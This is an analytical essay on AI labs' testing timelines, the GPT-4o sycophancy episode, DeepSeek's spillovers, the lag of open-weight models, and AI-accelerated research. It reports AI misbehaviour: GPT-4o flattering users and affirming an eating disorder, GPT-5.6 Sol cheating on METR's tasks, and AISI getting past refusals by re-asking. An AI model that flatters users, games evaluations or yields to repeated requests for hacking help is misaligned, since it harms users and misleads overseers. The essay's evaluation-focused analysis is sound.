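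Evaluators can avoid some of the delay by building new tests between releases. But the harder it is to predict what the next model will be able to do, the more of the design work has to wait until they have the model.

### A four-week test and a seven-week lead

Suppose a lab is seven weeks ahead of its nearest rival, about as long as the median leading model has stayed at the top since early 2024. If nothing else can happen during testing, a six-month (26-week) test would take 3.7 times as long as that lead, a four-week test would use 57 percent of it, and an eight-day test would use 16 percent.

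At its recent pace, the frontier on Epoch AI's capability index advances by about 1.1 points in four weeks, which is more than the gap between some of the leading models. The lab's model could therefore no longer be the best by the time testing ends.

OpenAI faced much less of this pressure with GPT-4, which led for 352 days even after six months of testing. If rivals would have released their models on the same dates regardless, OpenAI gave up only about a third of the time it could have led. It could not have known this in advance, but a lab that spent six months testing a model in 2026 would have had good reason to expect a different result.

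These figures are too high if the lab can test while it does other work. If three weeks of a four-week test take place while engineers finish the product and prepare servers, testing delays the release by one week, or 14 percent of the lead. But the model might still change during those three weeks, so the lab would need time at the end to repeat the most important tests.

*Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) notes that new drugs and aircraft may undergo several years of testing, and argues that AI models should be tested for longer as the risks or the complexity of the tests increase. But a drug can stay on sale for decades, while a frontier model may have a successor within months. If labs tested each model for several years, it would be obsolete by the time they released it. The comparison therefore supports more testing, but it doesn't show how much a lab could reasonably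 do before each release.

### The case for releasing early

*Iterative deployment* means releasing AI systems early and gradually, so that the developer can learn from each release before the next. Its supporters can argue that real use reveals problems that no practical test would find.

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer in one of every 100,000 conversations. Testers who hold 1,000 conversations have a 1 percent chance of seeing it. They would need about 300,000 to have a 95 percent chance. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If each had one conversation in the first week after release, the harmful answer would appear about 5,000 times. Automated testers could hold 300,000 conversations, but someone would have to think of the right kind of conversation and recognise the answer as harmful.

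Real users also do things that developers didn't expect. OpenAI found that many more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier, and testers may not have known to focus on these conversations. Gradual release gives schools, employers and security teams time to adapt to each small improvement, whereas a lab that held its models back for two years might release a much larger improvement all at once. A developer can also withdraw a bad version if it runs the model on its own computers.

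This is a strong case when harms are small, visible and reversible. It is much weaker for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, because withdrawing the model would not take back the instructions. A developer also can't recall an open-weight model. And users may not notice slow harms or connect them with the model. OpenAI itself says it tests for known severe risks before launch and uses real-world experience mainly to find subtler or unexpected problems.

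Gradual release also requires enough time between stages to learn from each one. OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, at the US government's request, and said it would continue testing before making the model widely available in the following weeks. OpenAI also gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations first, but planned to release it to paying ChatGPT users within days, according to The Next Web (2026). A few days may be enough to reveal a fault that affects many users, but probably not one that takes a month to cause harm.

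### GPT-4o in April 2025

One test of this argument is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI started sending to ChatGPT users on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished sending the next day. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* summarises a Bloomberg report in which ChatGPT celebrated hunger after a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations.

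OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model during training for answers that got a thumbs-up from users. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual automated evaluations, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. However, some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not specifically identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but the release process included no test for it.

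OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. The numbers were weak evidence because the trial measured whether users liked the answers, and the new training had rewarded the model for the same thing, so flattery that users enjoyed would score well in both.

By Sunday, OpenAI had seen enough complaints and other signs of a problem to act. It changed the model's general instructions late that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days.

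OpenAI then began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and said that behavioural problems such as deception or unreliability could now block a launch even if the measurements looked good. It also promised to give more weight to expert testers' impressions, explain the known limitations of updates, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before its general release.

The speed of the correction supports the case for iterative deployment. Users revealed within three days what OpenAI's evaluations had missed, and the company changed its process as a result. But its own testers had already noticed that something was wrong, so it could have learned at least part of the lesson without exposing hundreds of millions of people to the update. The update also went from a small trial to everyone in about a day, which is not very gradual. The volunteer stage OpenAI later proposed would have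 been a better example of iterative deployment.

It is also unclear how much the company learned in the longer term, because Altman returned to user signals in his "code red" memo seven months later, though OpenAI says the limits were tighter. The quick withdrawal also did little about the slower harms alleged in the lawsuits over GPT-4o, since the version OpenAI restored had been trained in a similar way.

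### Shorter tests and worse tests

OpenAI did not blame a lack of time for the GPT-4o failure. Another month of the same evaluations would probably have produced the same reassuring results, but a day spent investigating the testers' unease might have been enough to find the problem. Testing can fail because it is too short, but also because it measures the wrong thing or because managers ignore its warnings.

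Better access can partly make up for a shorter testing period. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint, a version without some of the usual restrictions, and the model's unedited reasoning. A week with all of these could be more useful than a month with an early version whose reasoning is hidden.

METR could not get a reliable measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated too often. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours, at least 24 times as long, if it counted cheating as success. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max seven months earlier, the same choice had changed the estimate by only about 40 percent. Longer access would not have solved this unless METR had used it to build tasks that were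 harder to cheat on.

Some evaluators want to test models earlier instead of lengthening the testing period before release. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, argued that a capable model with harmful goals could cause damage during training or internal tests, as the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face suggested. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation, which checks for harmful goals or behaviour, and required a model to pass it before staff could use the model. This protects against dangers that a longer pause before public release would not, though later training could still change the model.

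The published testing windows do not show how many dangers short tests miss. A lab that cuts its tests from two months to one week might lose very little, or it might miss the one capability that matters. Evaluators could get some evidence by continuing their tests for two months after each release and recording when they make each important discovery. They would need to keep their pre-release access, because, as Charnock and colleagues point out, safeguards and usage limits on the public version can hide what a model can do.

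## DeepSeek: how one firm's learning reaches its rivals

DeepSeek was one of the competitors that news reports blamed for OpenAI's shorter safety tests in early 2025. A few months earlier, hardly anyone outside the industry had heard of it. The founder of a Chinese hedge fund set up the company in Hangzhou in 2023. It released V3, a general-purpose model, on 26 December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model, on 20 January 2025. Both came close to the best American models, and anyone could download them. DeepSeek also published detailed papers on how it made them, so outsiders can trace much of what it learned from other labs and what other labs learned from it.

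### What DeepSeek borrowed and what it added

V3 is a Transformer, the type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that nearly all leading language models use. It is also a *mixture of experts*, which means it contains many small specialist networks and uses only a few of them for each piece of text. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but uses only 37 billion at a time. This makes it much cheaper to train and run than an ordinary model of the same size. Google and others had already published mixture-of-experts designs.

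DeepSeek improved the way mixture-of-experts models spread work among their experts. Such a model may keep choosing the same few experts while the chips that hold the others sit idle. The usual remedy is to penalise uneven use during training, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead slightly lowered the selection scores of overloaded experts and raised those of underused ones after every training step.

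Some of the savings came from engineering. Earlier papers had described training with 8-bit numbers, which use half the memory of the usual 16-bit ones, but DeepSeek says it was the first to show that this works for an extremely large model. Its engineers also wrote software that let chips calculate and exchange data at the same time. This was especially useful because DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia's H800, a chip Nvidia had designed with slower connections to comply with American export controls. Two other central parts of V3 came from DeepSeek's own previous model, V2.

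*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains how DeepSeek made R1. The company started with V3's base model and gave it problems with answers that a program could check. The model wrote several answers to each problem, and training made the better ones more likely and the worse ones less likely. Nobody showed the model how to reason, but its average score on a mathematics competition for American school students rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its answers also grew longer as it began to check its work and try other methods.

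The output of this early version, R1-Zero, was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek therefore added a few thousand examples of readable reasoning to the training. It then trained the model on other tasks, such as writing, and rewarded helpful and harmless answers. The final R1 followed instructions much better than R1-Zero but scored only slightly higher on the mathematics competition, at 79.8 percent.

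### What $5.6 million paid for

The most widely quoted figure about DeepSeek, that its model cost less than $6 million, covers only V3's final training. It comes from the V3 report, which multiplies 2.788 million hours of chip use by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million. DeepSeek explicitly left out its earlier research and its experiments with designs, methods and data. The calculation also leaves out salaries and uses a rental price rather than what DeepSeek paid for its chips.

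The figure also excludes the cost of training R1, the model that made it famous. DeepSeek later put that additional cost at about $294,000, again counting only chip time. Comparing either number with the hundreds of millions of dollars it takes to develop a leading model from scratch would be misleading, because development includes much more than the final training run.

Within these limits, the claim is plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used standard formulas to estimate that a model of V3's size should need about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the reported number. V3 therefore fits the known relationship between a model's size and the computing needed to train it. By Epoch AI's estimates, V3 took less than a sixth of the computing power used for GPT-4 and scored about seven points higher on the capability index. However, GPT-4 was 21 months older, and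 DeepSeek could draw on everything the industry had published in the meantime.

### How knowledge travels between labs

Papers are the most visible channel for spillovers. DeepSeek drew on other labs' papers to build V3, and competitors then drew on the papers DeepSeek published. Moonshot based the design of its Kimi K2 model (July 2025) closely on V3. Z.ai's GLM-5 (February 2026) adopted DeepSeek's method for handling long documents, in which the model concentrates on the most relevant parts of a text instead of processing everything at once.

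Open weights save a rival more work than a paper does, because the rival can start from a finished model and skip pre-training. DeepSeek released the weights of both R1 and R1-Zero. It also built on other companies' open weights, training Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models on R1's answers to make smaller reasoning models. Rivals still lack some of what DeepSeek learned, because it published only samples of its data and the weights contain no record of failed experiments.

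That further training is an example of *distillation*, training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. R1 wrote out solutions to many problems, and the smaller models performed better after learning to produce similar ones. DeepSeek also distilled the reasoning of an R1-type model into V3. A lab can do the same with a rival's closed model by paying for access and collecting the answers, so keeping the weights secret gives only partial protection.

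Staff who change employer take with them knowledge that nobody has written down, such as which promising ideas turned out to be useless. Fuli Luo, who co-wrote the R1 paper, later joined the electronics company Xiaomi to work on its MiMo models. It is hard to say how much her experience at DeepSeek contributed to MiMo's progress. Some people also take their knowledge out of the industry. The R1 paper gives new addresses for several authors, including at universities and a trading firm.

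Sometimes a rival needs to know only that something is possible. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which showed that training a model to reason at length worked very well, but OpenAI hid the model's full reasoning and most details of the method. Suppose a similar project would cost a lab $10 million and earn $50 million if it succeeded. If the lab thinks it has a 10 percent chance of success, its expected earnings are $5 million, which is less than the cost, so it will not start. If a rival's success raises that chance to 60 percent, its expected earnings rise to $30 million and it will start. DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model ten weeks after o1-preview, so it had probably started work before OpenAI's release. OpenAI's success may still have persuaded DeepSeek to invest more.

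R1 followed two months after that preview. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* calls it the first really capable open reasoning model and notes that open models had needed more than a year to match GPT-4. R1 probably took less time because it required only a relatively cheap addition to a base model DeepSeek already had, whereas matching GPT-4 required a new base model.

### Why some firms can use what others publish

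Thousands of firms could read the same papers as DeepSeek, but very few could have built V3. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal explained this kind of difference in *Absorptive Capacity* (1990). *Absorptive capacity* is a firm's ability to recognise useful outside knowledge, understand it and apply it, and it depends mostly on what the firm already knows. In slightly simplified form, their model is

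new knowledge = own research + γ × (θ × rivals' research + public research)

where θ is the share of rivals' research that leaks out and γ is the firm's absorptive capacity, both between 0 and 1. Suppose a firm does 10 units of research, its rivals do 80, half of that leaks out, and universities add another 10. There are then 50 units of outside knowledge for the firm to use. With a γ of 0.1 it ends up with 15 units of new knowledge, and with a γ of 0.8 it ends up with 50.

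A firm raises γ mainly by doing its own research, which produces discoveries and also makes the firm better at using other people's. A paper on 8-bit training was useful to DeepSeek because it had already built V2 and learned to run a large cluster of chips. Spillovers usually discourage research because rivals share the benefit, but in the model they can encourage it if a firm has to do research to keep up with what its rivals reveal.

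### Did DeepSeek copy American models?

Liu (2026) reports in *China's AI upstart DeepSeek drops new model* that OpenAI and Anthropic have accused DeepSeek of illegally distilling their models. American officials have made similar accusations about Chinese developers, according to NDTV. DeepSeek told the reviewers of its R1 paper that it had not trained R1 on reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that V3's base model was trained on web pages, some of which contain text generated by other companies' AI models.

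That text makes the accusation hard for outsiders to check. A model might resemble ChatGPT because its developer collected millions of ChatGPT's answers, or because it was trained on the many answers people had posted online. The same problem affects later claims. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios, and the suggestion remains unproven.

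The R1-Zero experiment is some evidence that copying was not essential. The model improved by solving problems with checkable answers, and o1's reasoning was hidden, so DeepSeek could not have copied it. But distillation could have contributed to V3, or to the examples used to make R1's output readable. OpenAI and Anthropic can see which accounts requested suspicious numbers of answers, but only DeepSeek knows what it trained on, so neither side's evidence alone would settle the question.

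### Altman's promise to release sooner

DeepSeek's R1 caused a sell-off of about $1 trillion in shares, according to a Bloomberg report that Investor.bg published in Bulgarian as *DeepSeek представя флагманския си AI модел една година след първоначалния пробив*. On 27 January 2025, a week after R1's release, Sam Altman wrote on X that the model was impressive, that it was invigorating to have a new competitor, and that OpenAI would bring some releases forward.

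OpenAI released a small reasoning model, o3-mini, four days later, on 31 January, but it had announced that schedule before R1 came out. In December it had said that o3-mini would come out around the end of January, and on 17 January, three days before R1's release, Altman wrote that the final version was ready and would ship in about two weeks. OpenAI had also planned to release the full o3 shortly after o3-mini, but did not do so until 16 April. It released Deep Research, a tool that writes reports from web sources, on 2 February. OpenAI had published no earlier date for Deep Research, so it could have moved that release forward.

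There is better evidence that R1 changed what OpenAI offered. R1 displayed its full reasoning, and in early February 2025 OpenAI began to show users a more detailed version of o3-mini's reasoning. That August, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since 2019. DeepSeek was probably one reason, though Meta and Alibaba had also been winning developers with open-weight models for years.

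R1's effect on investment was brief. According to Investor.bg, technology companies and investors began to question whether spending billions on AI was sensible, but spending then rose again. By April 2026, forecasts put American technology giants' investment in AI infrastructure at about $650 billion for the year.

### DeepSeek after R1

DeepSeek did not keep up the pace of early 2025. According to its release list, it updated V3 and R1 several times that year but did not release a preview of V4 until 24 April 2026. Qu reports in *China's DeepSeek Launches Long-Awaited AI Model* that the company had repeatedly delayed a major new model while Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba and ByteDance aggressively updated theirs.

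The larger version, V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters and runs on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. DeepSeek charged $3.48 per million output tokens (words or parts of words), compared with $25 for Claude Opus 4.6. But it lacked the computing power to serve many customers and was looking for outside investors for the first time.

V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model that CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had evaluated by May 2026. Within three months, GLM-5.2 and then Moonshot's Kimi K3 had overtaken it in government cybersecurity tests. DeepSeek released the finished V4 Pro in August and a smaller model, V4.1 Flash, in September. In October it updated V4.1 Flash, saying the new version was faster and gave shorter answers (Bloomberg, *DeepSeek Pushes Out Updated AI Model It Says is Faster, Leaner*, 2026). In November it opened more of its app's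 features, such as web search, to outside developers. By late 2026 DeepSeek was one of several strong Chinese developers, and some of its competitors were using methods it had published.

### How far open-weight models trail

Epoch AI measures the lag of open-weight models by taking the best one available on each day and finding the most recent date when no model was significantly better. The average lag was three months between January 2023 and October 2025, and four months between January and May 2026. The later figure rises to six months if the open-weight model must have a higher score, not just a statistically close one. Because this stricter test adds two months, the one-month increase in the average is weak evidence that the gap is growing.

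The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the gap between open-weight and closed models in cybersecurity is narrowing. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, performed about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

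CAISI put V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own test results suggested a gap closer to two months, although the company estimated three to six, according to The Indian Express' *DeepSeek unveils new, low-cost V4 AI models*. The choice of tests may explain the difference. In CAISI's evaluation, V4 Pro scored within three percentage points of GPT-5.5 on three sets of mathematics competition problems, but on an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, it scored 44 percent to GPT-5.5's 78 percent. Developers can train their models to do well on public tests, or report only the favourable results, but they can't prepare as easily for a test they have never seen.

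| Source | Open-weight models | Skills tested | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Epoch AI | Best available, January 2023 to October 2025 | General | 3 |
| Epoch AI | Best available, January to May 2026 | General | 4 (6 on the stricter test) |
| AISI | Released January to September 2025 | Cybersecurity | 6–10 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro (2026) | Cybersecurity | 4–7 |
| CAISI | V4 Pro (2026) | Five fields, including cybersecurity | 8 |
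| DeepSeek's own estimate | V4 (2026) | General | 3–6 |

Epoch AI acknowledges its figures may be too low, partly because it relies on public tests. Labs also keep some of their best models private, so the true frontier may be further ahead than any of these comparisons suggest.

### Smaller rewards and shorter leads

Spillovers have two opposite effects on a race. Suppose a new model costs $250 million to develop and earns an extra $80 million a month until an open-weight model can do the same work. If that takes 12 months, the lab earns an extra $960 million. If it takes four, the lab earns only $320 million, so it has much less reason to hurry, or to build the model at all.

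But a short lead also makes extra testing harder to afford. If the lab spends another month on tests and the open-weight model still arrives on the same date, the lab loses $80 million with either lead. It remains very profitable with the 12-month lead, but with the four-month lead it earns $240 million, which doesn't cover its costs.

How much of its lead a firm loses by delaying a release therefore depends on how its followers learn. Followers that rely on distillation can't start until the model is on sale, so an extra month of tests delays them by a month too, and the lead stays about as long. But followers can keep working while the leader tests if they rely on papers, former employees or their own research. Distillation lowers the leader's profits, but it gives the leader less reason to shorten its tests than the other channels do.

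It is unclear which effect is stronger in practice, because labs are far less open than those in the version of Li Gan's model where openness slows the race. The recovery in investment after R1 is a sign that the smaller reward did not slow the industry much, though nobody knows how much companies would have spent without DeepSeek. Profits are still under pressure. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, a group that campaigns against monopolies, argues in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that OpenAI and Anthropic are vulnerable to cheaper models despite their many users.

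### When nobody can withdraw a model

A developer that releases a model's weights can no longer withdraw the model, and AISI points out that it also can't monitor how people use it, block dangerous users or repair the safeguards on existing copies. Guo and colleagues judged R1 moderately safe by itself, about as safe as GPT-4o, and safer with an external system that controls risky requests. But people who download R1 can leave that system out, and the R1 paper warns that further training could remove the model's built-in protections.

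Few people own servers that can run a model as large as V4 Pro, but others can rent them. AISI estimated that one attempt at its simulated attack cost $1.19 with V4 Pro and about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus. V4 Pro occasionally refused shorter hacking tasks, and AISI got around this by asking again a few times. Open weights also help defenders and safety researchers, who can study a model in detail and run it without sending private data to its developer. A developer has to weigh these benefits against the risks before releasing the weights, because it can't undo the release if someone discovers a danger later.

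Assessors can therefore treat tests of a closed model as an early warning of what anyone may be able to download a few months later. AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in cyber capability in April 2026, with GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. At a lag of four to seven months, open-weight models would reach that level between August and November, though AISI cautions that it can't predict from its measurements whether they will. Kimi K3, released in July, was still well behind. It averaged 17 steps in a simulated attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models, according to TechInformed.

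The lag also gives software companies time to fix weaknesses, and other organisations time to install the fixes, before similar tools become widely available. They can use that time only if someone promptly tests the closed model and tells them what it can do. If a lab uses a model internally for three months before outsiders examine it, most of a four-month lag may be over by the time the warning arrives.

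Developers can give assessors a last chance to test an open-weight model before its weights are public by offering it through their own service first. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 this way on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The two institutes found that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks if someone directed it and gave it initial access. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. Eleven days are enough for a preliminary assessment but leave little time to strengthen the safeguards and test them again. Once the weights are public, a better safeguard protects only the people who choose to install it.

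## Anthropic and OpenAI: using AI models to build the next ones

Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI now give much of their programming, and some of their experiments, to AI agents, which are models that can use software and work through a long task by themselves. A new model can therefore help to build its successor before any customer has used it. A lab can get this help much sooner than it can learn from a rival, because it has to wait for the rival to publish a paper, release a model or lose an employee.

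*Recursive self-improvement* is when an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Neither company claims to have reached it. Partial automation could still speed up a lab considerably, but how much depends on which parts of the work the models do.

### One research cycle

Suppose a researcher thinks a different mix of training data would make the next model better at mathematics. She decides the idea is worth trying, then writes code to prepare the data and train a small model on it. She starts the training run, waits, and compares the new model with an otherwise identical one trained on the old mix. Then she and her colleagues decide whether to use the new mix to train a large, expensive model.

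Models save the most time on coding, but they also help to diagnose failures. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging option that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two to three days.

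The training run depends mainly on chips. A model can make the training code more efficient, but the researcher still has to wait for the run to finish.

Models contribute less to ideas and decisions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts the output of the company's research agents into six kinds of work: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Writing code dominated in January 2026. By August the agents were doing more of everything, especially technical help and the monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning was still a tiny fraction of their output. OpenAI measured output in tokens, which understates planning somewhat, because a decision may take one sentence and a program thousands of lines.

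Anthropic tested research judgement more directly. It found 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher had taken an unproductive direction. It showed Claude models the work up to each point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51 percent of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time in April 2026.

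These results make the models look better than they are, because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had made a poor choice. At 127 other moments when the researcher's next move was strong, the models' suggestions beat it only about 20 percent of the time. Claude could probably have saved some researchers from a detour, but the test provides little evidence about whether it would choose better projects.

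### What the labs count

Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its shared codebase in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company launched its programming agent, Claude Code. The count is cautious in some respects, because Anthropic can't trace all of Claude's code and counts files generated by other software as not Claude's. The company's leaders have given a figure of 90 percent or more, which includes scripts and experimental code.

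The share of code that Claude writes is easier to measure than the code's value. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80 percent of those lines, the remaining 20 percent would be 1.6 times an engineer's total output in 2024. Yet at least one employee had not written any code for months. Much of the remaining 20 percent may be automatically generated files and code that Claude wrote but that was not attributed to it. Anthropic says that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

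Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. These percentages are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and they don't show whether Claude led the most important projects.

Anthropic tests every new Claude model on how much it can speed up code that trains a small AI model. The faster code must still pass the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The size of the gain depends on how inefficient the original code was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. The comparison between models is more useful, since they all started from the same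 code.

OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that the research staff worked, whereas before June they had worked less than the staff. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, this measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The total also includes time that agents spend on failed approaches.

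The agents also needed supervision. Over the previous six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the *successful* tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. An agent that needs one correction in a day's work can still save a lot of time, but someone has to watch for mistakes.

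### Why coding ten times faster is not enough

A large speedup in one step produces a much smaller speedup overall, because the other steps take as long as before. The table illustrates this with invented step lengths for a research cycle that originally takes 100 days.

| Step | Original (days) | Coding 10 times faster (days) | Coding 10 times and reading of results 5 times faster (days) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
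| Choosing an idea | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Writing code | 40 | 4 | 4 |
| Training run | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Reading the results | 15 | 15 | 3 |
| Deciding what to do | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 64 | 52 |
| Speed-up of the whole cycle | 1 | 1.56 | 1.92 |

Computer scientists call this *Amdahl's law*. If a step takes up a share p of the time and becomes s times faster, then

speed-up of the cycle = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

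With p = 0.4 and s = 10, the speed-up is 1 / 0.64, or 1.56. Even if coding took no time, the speed-up would be only 1.67. A second tenfold improvement in coding would therefore add very little, and the lab would gain more from faster training runs or decisions.

Faster coding can also make other steps slower. As Anthropic's staff produced more code, human review became a bottleneck. If the extra code in the example added ten days of review, the cycle would take 74 days instead of 64, and the speed-up would fall to 1.35. A lab under competitive pressure then has a reason to review less, or to have a model review the code.

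Anthropic has already automated part of this work. A Claude reviewer reads every proposed change before it enters the codebase. The company tested the reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the Claude website, all of which people had missed.

Amdahl's law can also understate the benefit, because it describes one cycle at a time, while a researcher with several agents can prepare several experiments at once. In August 2026, OpenAI's researchers who ran experiments ran more per person than in any other month since the company started counting in January 2025. OpenAI also had far more computing power by then, so agents don't explain the whole increase. And experiments that run at the same time have to share the available chips.

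Some of the work that AI models do would otherwise not have been done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic would probably not have assigned anyone to the job for that long, so the fixes made its system more reliable but did not free up four years for research.

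### Lessons in tools and models

Several OpenAI teams have held office hours to help researchers with stubborn technical problems in their experiments. Attendance declined in 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Researchers also posted fewer questions in one of the main internal help channels, and they increasingly get answers from coding agents instead.

An engineer who learned something useful might once have passed it on only to the few colleagues who asked her. If she now adds it to an agent's instructions or an automated check, everyone can use it the next day. A lab could also train its next model on records of its own research, including failed experiments that rivals never see.

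The people in the organisation may learn less. One Anthropic employee described days when everything broke and they had no idea why, or what they had been working on. Their colleagues may not know either if they too have left the details to Claude. In James March's simulation, an organisation learned less when its members adopted its official beliefs too quickly. Researchers who all consult the same model might likewise drop unusual ideas too early, though neither company has published evidence of this.

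An unreleased model gives a lab an advantage because competitors can't buy access to it for their own research until it is released. The lab therefore has good reason to use it internally as soon as possible. Fudenberg and Koh's model of secret development fits this situation well, but it assumes that a hidden AI model is harmless, which is doubtful when agents already have access to a lab's code and computers.

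### Has Anthropic doubled its pace?

If models make research faster, the lab gets better models sooner, and these could make research faster still. This loop runs away only if research keeps speeding up. Suppose the first generation of models takes 12 months to develop and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The generations then take 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, and in principle an unlimited number would fit into 24 months. If they instead take 12, 6, 6 and 6 months, the lab doubles its pace once and then stays at that pace.

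In August 2026 Anthropic's public position was that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared this with the private version of the same report, which METR had seen. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators. The public statement was therefore much weaker evidence against a doubling than it appeared.

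METR studied Anthropic for 11 weeks, from August to October, with access to unreleased models' results, data on training and interviews with staff. It published its conclusions on 5 November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall estimate was about two, but it considered anything from 1.3 to 3 possible.

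METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that the use of AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If Anthropic's pace doubled and AI contributed 80 percent of the increase, the pace would have risen by only about 20 percent without AI. Staff told METR that they mostly used the models as assistants and that fully autonomous contributions were still less important.

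In informal polls, employees with access to the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence, because employees answered with little thought and individual productivity isn't the same as the company's pace. Still, a 12-fold individual gain is compatible with a doubling of the company's pace. By Amdahl's law, making 55 percent of the research cycle 12 times faster would double the speed of the whole cycle.

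The published evidence is hard to check. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to verify, but said that explaining the speed-up would give others a roadmap for going faster. Spillovers give a lab a reason to withhold information that outsiders need to judge how much time they have.

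There are several reasons to doubt that a runaway loop has begun. METR acknowledged that the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, where models may improve faster than in other work, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. The estimate also depends on models that Anthropic had not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could support the view that Mythos was a one-off jump and the rate of progress had otherwise not changed, but he thinks the newer internal models make that view untenable.

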